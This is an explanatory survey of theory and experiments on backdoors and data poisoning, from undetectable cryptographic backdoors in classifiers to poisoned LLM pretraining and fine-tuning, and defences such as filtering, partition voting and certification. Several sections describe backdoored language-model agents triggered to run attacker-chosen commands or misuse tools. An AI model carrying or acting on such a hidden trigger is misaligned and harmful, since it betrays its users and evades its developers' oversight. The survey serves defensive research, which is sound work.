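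Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a spam filter so that it passes any email that meets some secret condition. The defender may want to train an accurate filter despite the poisoned data, detect the tampering, work out the secret condition, or remove the backdoor. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a filter that still passes every email meeting the condition can be accurate, because such emails almost never occur by chance.

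### What the data are worth in principle

If computing time is unlimited, a detector given the training data and the training program does at least as well as one given only the weights, because it can use them to produce a set of weights itself. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to rank detectors by the information they are given. A detector that is also given the exact distribution of clean examples does better still.

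Even that third detector can't catch every kind of poison. For example, suppose that inputs consist of 100 yes/no features and that all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are equally likely in clean data. The attacker draws inputs from a secret, random tenth of the combinations. Even if the attacker replaces the whole data set, the poisoned data look exactly like clean data until an input repeats, which becomes likely only after about 350 trillion examples.

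Pichler and colleagues prove that such cases defeat any detector that must work against all attackers, unless the number of possible examples is very small. Their definition counts any sufficiently different distribution as a backdoor, whether or not it does harm. The result therefore doesn't rule out detectors that look for particular kinds of attack, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that some of these work.

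### Weights that look honest

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but can alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

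The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A bank that can only query the backdoored model cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. If the bank can also read the weights, it may notice the part that checks signatures, but it still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

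The second construction is undetectable even if the bank has both the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer is random and fixed and training adjusts only the last layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so inspecting the data doesn't help, but it draws the random numbers from a hidden-direction distribution instead of a Gaussian. If the lattice problems behind LWE are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the substitution. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on the hardness of planted clique.

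*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to some deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses d input numbers to m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The distributions of honest and backdoored models then differ by only about √(m/d). If d is 1,000,000 and m is 100, even the best possible detector is right about 50.5% of the time, ignoring logarithmic factors.

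Unlimited computing power doesn't help because honest networks of this kind have the same weakness. They almost always contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find these pairs efficiently. The company's advantage is that it can find such a partner for any input. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a flaw in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. That backdoor is undetectable, but it gives the company no exclusive power because outsiders without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the company's do.

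### Judging one input at a time

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
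3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction p of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and must decide which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw as many inputs as it likes. Requiring the trigger to be random seriously restricts the attacker, but without this requirement the defender could not detect a backdoor. The attacker could take two functions that rarely disagree and use a point of disagreement as the trigger, and the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

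With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if p is well below 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The defender can trust most of the function's answers, though not the one at the given input. It therefore uses the function to label a batch of random inputs, learns a new function from that batch, and records the new function's prediction at the given input. It repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the original function's answer, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

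Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and f* differs from f on one input in 100,000. With batches of 20,000 inputs, at most a fifth of the batches contain an input where the two functions differ. By the bounds in the proof, the defender loses the game about 0.15% of the time.

This defence is efficient for any class that can be learned efficiently from clean data, such as halfspaces. Halfspaces are hard to learn under label noise, but that doesn't matter here because a backdoor of this kind changes so few labels that most batches are entirely clean.

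Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input, and each series ends in a leaf that gives the answer. If the tree has 1,000 leaves and inputs are uniformly random, the chance that an input goes through 30 or more tests is below one in a million. A backdoor that affects extremely few inputs needs a long series of tests to single them out. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes through unusually many tests, without learning anything.

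The defence fails if f can be any program of reasonable size. An efficient defender can then do no better than guess at random, even with the complete program and the trigger. Christiano and colleagues prove this under standard cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of an obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

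Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, though trained networks are often hard to understand in a looser sense. A defender who saw the secret key used to build the program could recognise the trigger at once. ARC, the research organisation where they did this work, suggests that information about how a model was trained might similarly help expose behaviour hidden in its weights.

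### To install a rule is to learn it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a sample S of inputs labelled by V, which pairs triggers with a malicious response and other inputs with normal ones. A public training procedure turns S into a model. There is also an efficient test B, which determines whether the model gives the malicious response to an input x. Now consider the function

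h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

h depends on V only through the labelled examples in S. If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on most inputs, so training the model and applying the test is a learning algorithm for V. For instance, if the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs, h is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

An attacker therefore can't efficiently install a rule that is too hard to learn. A pseudorandom function is such a rule, unless the examples also reveal its key. If the attacker does install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct it by running the same training procedure. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender who sees the inputs also sees the key. Otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and the same proof applies.

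The result about hard rules is the more informative of the two. A defender who has the model and the test B can already check any input by running the model on it, however the attacker installed the backdoor, but may not have a trigger to check. In the signature backdoor, anyone can recognise a valid signature but only the attacker can produce one. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule, which he notes is different from finding an input that satisfies it.

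Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. Only one weight, in a secret position, was non-zero in the easy version, while all 16 were random in the hard version, which makes the hard rule a close relative of the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

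The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples. The attacker's model learned to give a fixed malicious response to triggers, and the defender's model learned to detect them. Kaneko then measured how often each model was right on new inputs, half of which were triggers.

| 10,000 triggers in training | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
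| Easy rule | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard rule | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment tests only what ordinary fine-tuning can learn, and another algorithm might still learn the rule.

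In a second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. Kaneko tried sample sizes that rose about threefold at each step. To reduce the error to 5%, the defender typically needed the same sample size as the attacker or one step more. He also tested a defender who started with only the weights, used an existing tool, Piccolo, to guess likely trigger strings, and then labelled texts by how the model responded. This defender did as well as the first with one or two strings, but needed about three times as many examples with three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. For simple rules, a defender can therefore obtain usable triggers from the weights alone.

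The pattern was the same for three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers. The attacker's models were right 86%, 79% and 90% of the time, and the defender's were right 84%, 80% and 88% of the time.

The theorem has three important limits:

- It requires an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has fired. In the experiments the malicious response was a fixed sentence, which is easy to recognise, but subtly bad advice might not be.
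- It excludes attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key, or who tamper with the training randomness or the weights. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than labels, and no known poisoning attack uses such a route to become cryptographically hard to reconstruct.
- It gives the defender a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers.

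### Finding the triggers in the training set

A defender with the mixed training set has every example the attacker used, but the examples aren't marked as triggers. If the malicious response is conspicuous, the defender can search for it and recover the attacker's sample. But if the attacker labels its emails "not spam", the defender might have to find 500 of them among 600,000 honest emails with the same label. Training on the whole set would only reproduce the backdoor.

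Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyse this situation for triggers that don't change an input's true label, such as an odd character added to a spam email. They assume that some function in the class labels all clean inputs correctly and that the learner uses ERM. The attack can then succeed only if the class has enough spare capacity to memorise false labels on inputs that never occur in clean data.

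Halfspaces have spare capacity if the clean inputs lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, because changing the weights in the unused directions doesn't change how clean inputs are classified. They have none if the clean inputs fill a convex region and the triggers have to lie inside it. Where the attack is possible, the number of poisoned examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny.

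If the defender knows which changes could serve as triggers, it can use adversarial training, which looks for a classifier that gives each training example its stated label even after any of those changes. To fit the clean spam, the classifier must label spam with the odd character as spam, but the poisoned examples label such messages as legitimate. With enough poisoned examples, no classifier can fit both, and the high training error reveals the attack. If the training error is low, the classifier resists the trigger. Manoj and Blum confirmed on images of handwritten digits that the training error rises with the amount of poison.

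Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out the poison is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists triggers. A resistant classifier disagrees with the false labels, so the defender can delete the examples whose labels differ from its predictions. Conversely, adversarial training on a well-filtered set produces a resistant classifier. The equivalence holds for efficient algorithms only if adversarial training is efficient. Adversarial training is efficient for linear classifiers when the possible changes are suitably limited, but Manoj and Blum warn that it may be intractable elsewhere. The defender also has to know the possible triggers in advance.

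Some poison doesn't create contradictions of this kind. The hidden-direction attacks on means and covariances use no labels, and no efficient SQ algorithm can find the shift. A defender can therefore have all the data and still be unable to find the poison in a reasonable time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that poisoning the data probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral methods, which are similar to filtering, would find the poison. Hidden-direction poison can pass such tests, but it does a different kind of damage from a backdoor. When the task is to estimate a Gaussian mean, it adds little to the error that no defender can avoid. Nobody seems to have used it to plant a backdoor that works on inputs the attacker chooses. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out such a backdoor, because the attacker would design the inputs around a secret.

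Corrupted labels can do much more damage to a halfspace, but the defender would notice, because the filter would also fail on ordinary email.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that it can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to do this when the true labels follow a simple pattern of a known type. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, spread evenly over some convex region, and the true label is close to a linear function of them. The defender wants a reliable prediction at x*, which the attacker may have chosen:

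1. Pick two random points on a line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input.
2. Ask the model for its predictions at those two points.
3. Extend the straight line through the two predictions to x*.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The defender never uses the model's answer at x*. The model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, so its answers at the random points are almost always good. The number of queries doesn't grow with d, and the method needs no training data. But it magnifies small errors, because in high dimensions the two random points tend to be much closer to each other than to x*. For d = 100, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on nearly all inputs to guarantee accuracy to within 1 at x*. A refined version magnifies errors somewhat less and prevents the attacker from pushing predictions systematically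 in one direction, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

Another method works for uniformly random ±1 inputs when the true labels are close to a combination of a few parities, as they are for functions of a few coordinates and shallow decision trees. The defender uses the model only to find which parities matter, then estimates the weight of each from trusted examples. The resulting classifier is essentially the same whatever backdoor the model contained.

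The weights can be more useful than the data when the defender is looking for a parity. Parities are hard to find from random examples when some labels are wrong, but easy to find by querying a model on chosen inputs. This doesn't contradict the ranking by Pichler and colleagues, because a defender with the data could train a model and query it, although training takes time.

A defender with enough trusted examples can discard the suspect model and train a new one, so these methods are useful only when they take fewer resources than retraining. If the only available data are the poisoned ones, retraining may reinstall the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make no security assumption about the model. Its average accuracy matters, but the defender can check that with a few trusted examples. Their assumption that the true labels are simple is much harder to justify for a task like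 spam detection.

Remedies that need less computation and apply more generally have weaker guarantees. One remedy in the 2022 paper is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises triggers that consist of very small changes, but an attacker who knows how much the defender alters the inputs can use larger changes. Further training may not help, because an attacker can rewrite any network, without changing its behaviour, so that gradient descent leaves it exactly as it is, as proved in the 2022 paper.

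### How severe are the worst cases?

The table compares the main results for efficient defenders. The first two rows favour the defender. The third depends on an SQ bound, and the last three depend on unproved hardness assumptions.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender can do | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that follow a secret rule | As many labelled triggers as the attacker used | Reconstruct the rule | Chosen response to triggers |
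| Mislabelled examples with a trigger | The mixed training set and a list of possible triggers | Detect the attack or resist it, if adversarial training is efficient | Chosen response to triggers |
| Points along a secret direction | The mixed training set | Limit the shift but not find it | Slightly larger error in a Gaussian mean |
| 1% of labels, with arbitrary inputs | The mixed training set | Little better than guess | Useless halfspace, but visibly so |
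| Training randomness | The weights and clean training data | Not detect the backdoor in some networks | Wrong answers after slight changes to any input |
| The whole program | The program and a random trigger | Not recognise the trigger | Wrong answer on the trigger |

The fifth row shows that clean training data are not enough to make a model trustworthy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or that several organisations could generate them together so that no single one controls the result. The company would then have to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data with those numbers. Cryptographic methods for such proofs exist, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training.

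This works only if the customer knows which program the company should run. A customer who is also paying for the company's expertise has no agreed program to check against, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that case open.

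## Do the bounds apply to deep networks?

Most of the lower bounds apply to deep networks, but most of the guarantees don't. A lower bound that covers every efficient learner, whatever kind of hypothesis it outputs, also covers efficient training of a network. The guarantees depend on assumptions that large networks rarely meet. They also limit only the average error, which hardly changes when an attacker plants a backdoor.

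### Which assumptions hold

The guarantees cover simple classes such as halfspaces, and the number of examples required grows with the VC dimension. Kaneko notes that a large language model's VC dimension makes such bounds loose. The efficient algorithms also need inputs that are Gaussian, log-concave or uniformly random. A trusted sample of unlabelled inputs can replace exact knowledge of such a distribution, but the proofs don't cover text or photographs.

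The theorems usually hold η fixed as the data grow, but an attacker who posts a fixed number of documents on the web controls a shrinking share of the data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents can be as little as 0.00016% of the training text. If only 0.00016% of labels were wrong, OPT would be below the threshold of about (log d)/d in up to about 10 million dimensions (with constants set to one), so even a halfspace on arbitrary inputs would be efficiently learnable.

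The assumption of a worst-case attacker partly holds. Someone who posts on the web can add documents but can't delete other people's, and usually has to post before the developer collects the data. This kind of attack is closer to Huber contamination than to nasty noise. But the attacker may well know the defence, since some developers publish their filters.

### Average error and triggers

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 0.1% of 10 million emails, or 10,000. If 0.01% of the emails contain a trigger, the filter could misclassify all 1,000 of them, and they would make up only a tenth of its mistakes. A test on 10,000 emails would find about ten mistakes and include about one email with a trigger.

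A better bound on average error wouldn't necessarily prevent a backdoor. With η at 0.00016%, an error of at most 2η allows about three mistakes per million emails, so a trigger that occurs in one email per million can still work every time. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in ordinary email, no limit on average error protects against it, because the attacker adds the string when needed. Manoj and Blum point out that the training error doesn't reveal the backdoor either, since the model fits the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones.

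Some research on poisoned language models also measures only average quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share of its training data rises, and explicitly leaves out whether a backdoor works.

### How many documents it takes

Until 2025, experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.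 With three runs per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

The backdoor was supposed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text. Using 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models given the standard amount. The attack failed with 100 documents.

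Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the attacker wanted a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded.

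These results agree with Manoj and Blum's theorem that the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. But the theorem greatly overestimates that number for language models. It requires at least as many poisoned examples as the VC dimension, which for a network is typically at least on the order of the number of weights, so the attack would need billions of poisoned examples rather than 250.

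Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

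Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the 5,000 lists, so training can link the German to the task. The added lists show the same task without any German, so only the name still predicts German. They found the same effect in a small image classifier, where adding 9,000 clean images to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 10% to 61%.

The theorems are consistent with this because they bound the damage from the best attack that changes at most a fraction η of the data, and an attacker allowed to change a larger fraction can always change less. But η alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a given set of poisoned examples is.

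Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more harmful backdoor that makes an agent run a command the attacker chose. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three stages. The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the final agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

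| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses.

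The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this attack. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the success rate for the rare string fell from 20% to 1.4%, though they did only one run at each poisoning rate. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour, and nobody has yet shown how the number for this behaviour changes with the size of the corpus.

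It also isn't clear that larger models are always more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poison that favours one company over a competitor and has no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference was 54.0%, against 51.3% for a clean model. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest sizes kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may have removed more of this poison than of the backdoor because clean fine-tuning data includes many ordinary questions but no triggers. However, the experiments also differ in other ways.

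### Guarantees for a single prediction

To protect against triggers, a defender needs a guarantee about the specific input being classified. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by splitting the training set into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example affects only one model.

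Suppose a defender trains 51 spam filters this way, and 35 of them classify an email as spam while 16 classify it as legitimate. An attacker who adds or deletes one training email can change at most one vote. Nine changed votes would leave the count at 26 to 25, still in favor of spam, but a tenth could reverse the answer. The answer is therefore certified against any nine additions or deletions. (Replacing an email counts as two changes, since the old and new emails may belong to different parts.) The certificate is valid even if the training set is already poisoned. If an attacker added at most nine of its emails, deleting them wouldn't change the answer, so clean data would have given the same one.

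The same reasoning applies to an email that contains a trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger wouldn't also fool models trained on clean data.

Accuracy falls because each model is trained on so little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, Levine and Feizi used 50 models with 1,000 images each. The vote was right on 70% of test images, and for at least half of all test images it was both right and certified against nine additions or deletions. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of certified changes fell to five. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 models reached 96% accuracy, and half the test images were certified against 448 changes to a training set of 60,000.

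Later work has gradually improved the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 images by up to 3.9 percentage points without losing accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. For attackers who can only change labels, it calculates how many changes each model can withstand, using the fact that extremely wide networks behave like a simpler kind of model. On CIFAR-10, ten models are then certified to withstand up to 26.5% more wrong labels, for the median image, than 1,000 models are under the old assumption.

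A language model's answer is a long series of predictions, and an attacker who changes one word can affect all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore also certify a weaker guarantee than an unchanged answer, which is that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. They can certify this for an agent's tool calls when the attacker changes up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests of actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Voting is slow because many models have to process each word.

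Certificates of this kind still look out of reach for pretraining. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, a defender needs at least 501 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-parameter model into 501 parts leaves about 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

A certified answer can also be wrong. A filter that classifies every email as legitimate never changes its answer, whatever the attacker does, but it misclassifies all spam. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a learner that certifies correctness instead. For each input x, the learner outputs a label and a level η. The label must be correct if the target function belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction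 η of the training set. This guarantee must hold even if the attacker knew x in advance.

Such a learner can run ERM twice, requiring a different label for x each time. Suppose that, among 1,000 training emails, the best function that classifies x as spam makes 12 mistakes, and the best one that classifies it as legitimate makes 80. If x were legitimate, the target would make at least 80 mistakes, so the attacker would have had to corrupt at least 80 emails. The learner can therefore output "spam" with a level of 7.9% (79 emails). An attacker can lower the level but can't make the learner confidently wrong.

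Balcan and colleagues prove that this is essentially the best possible. If two functions that each make few enough mistakes disagree about x, no learner can tell which is the target. For halfspaces with log-concave inputs, they also give a polynomial-time version that works under malicious noise.

The method would almost never give a confident answer for deep networks. Manoj and Blum cite experiments in which networks fit even random labels. If some network fits the whole training set and classifies x as spam, another probably fits it and classifies x as legitimate. Both runs of ERM would then end with zero mistakes, and the level would be zero. Partition voting doesn't depend on the function class, so it works for networks but can't certify that an answer is correct.

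### Filtering the data

Developers could try to remove the poison before training. Older filters looked for examples that were unusual for their label and did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite work by Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang among the evidence that such filters fail once the attacker adapts. An attacker who knows the filter's rule can check poisoned examples against it and use only those that pass.

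Filters for web text mostly target low quality, not poison. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison these filters let through, using saved copies of web pages to avoid posting anything. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, the text survived extraction from the page 72% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the filters of a public training pipeline. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which isn't significantly different.

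Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, companies' private filters may catch more of these attempts, and many websites block automated posts. Current filters evaluate each page as a whole, so Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately.

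A filter would have to find nearly all of the poison. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are enough for an attack to work, as in the gibberish experiment, a filter must catch 99% of 10,000 poisoned documents to be safe. Hu and colleagues add that their poison reads like ordinary technical writing, so there is little for a filter to detect. Training a model on a suspicious batch alone can also fail to reveal poison, as the German experiment shows. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

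### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that poisoning may be less threatening than people believed, because an attacker needs a backdoor that is hard both to detect and to remove. Using more poison makes a backdoor easier to detect, and using less makes it easier to remove. Their defences stopped all six attacks they tested and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for the much larger ImageNet. *SilentCall* describes a similar constraint. The attacker needs enough poison to install the backdoor, but if there is more poisoned data than clean data, the model also misbehaves without the trigger.

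The six attacks came from earlier papers, however, so nobody had designed them to defeat these defences. The same problem affects a test in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), where an attack optimised against a single network barely reduced the accuracy of a partition vote. The paper attributes this partly to the attack not being adapted to voting, and describes adapted attacks as an open problem. Given what happened to the early filters, success against existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will last.

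Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage too, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage is limited if the defender publishes its method and keeps collecting data from the web, since the attacker can then adapt the next batch of poison.

Each side seems right about a different kind of theorem. A defender who expects adaptive attackers has good reason to want worst-case guarantees. But the lower bounds often describe situations that an attacker with a few hundred documents couldn't create. The bounds for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, for example, use labels that even the best halfspace gets wrong nearly half the time.

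### From one ReLU to many

The hardness of fitting a single ReLU to corrupted labels carries over to networks in one sense. Suppose an efficient algorithm could always do nearly as well as the best network with 1,000 ReLUs. A single ReLU is a special case of such a network, with the other 999 switched off, so the best network's loss is never higher than the best single ReLU's. The algorithm would therefore do nearly as well as the best single ReLU, which the lower bounds rule out. Using a bigger network doesn't help, because on the striped labels used in those proofs, any network that an efficient algorithm can find does hardly better than always predicting 0.

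The bounds don't imply that networks do badly on other data. If the best single ReLU has a loss of 0.3 on some data set and a trained network reaches 0.05, the network has beaten the benchmark without solving the hard problem. The bounds also don't show how much damage an attacker can do to a network. Kaneko notes that efficient learning fails for any class that can represent one-way functions, and networks of polynomial size can. Such networks are therefore hard to learn in the worst case, even from clean data. To measure how much difficulty contamination adds, theorists would first need a class of networks and inputs for which efficient training provably works on clean data.
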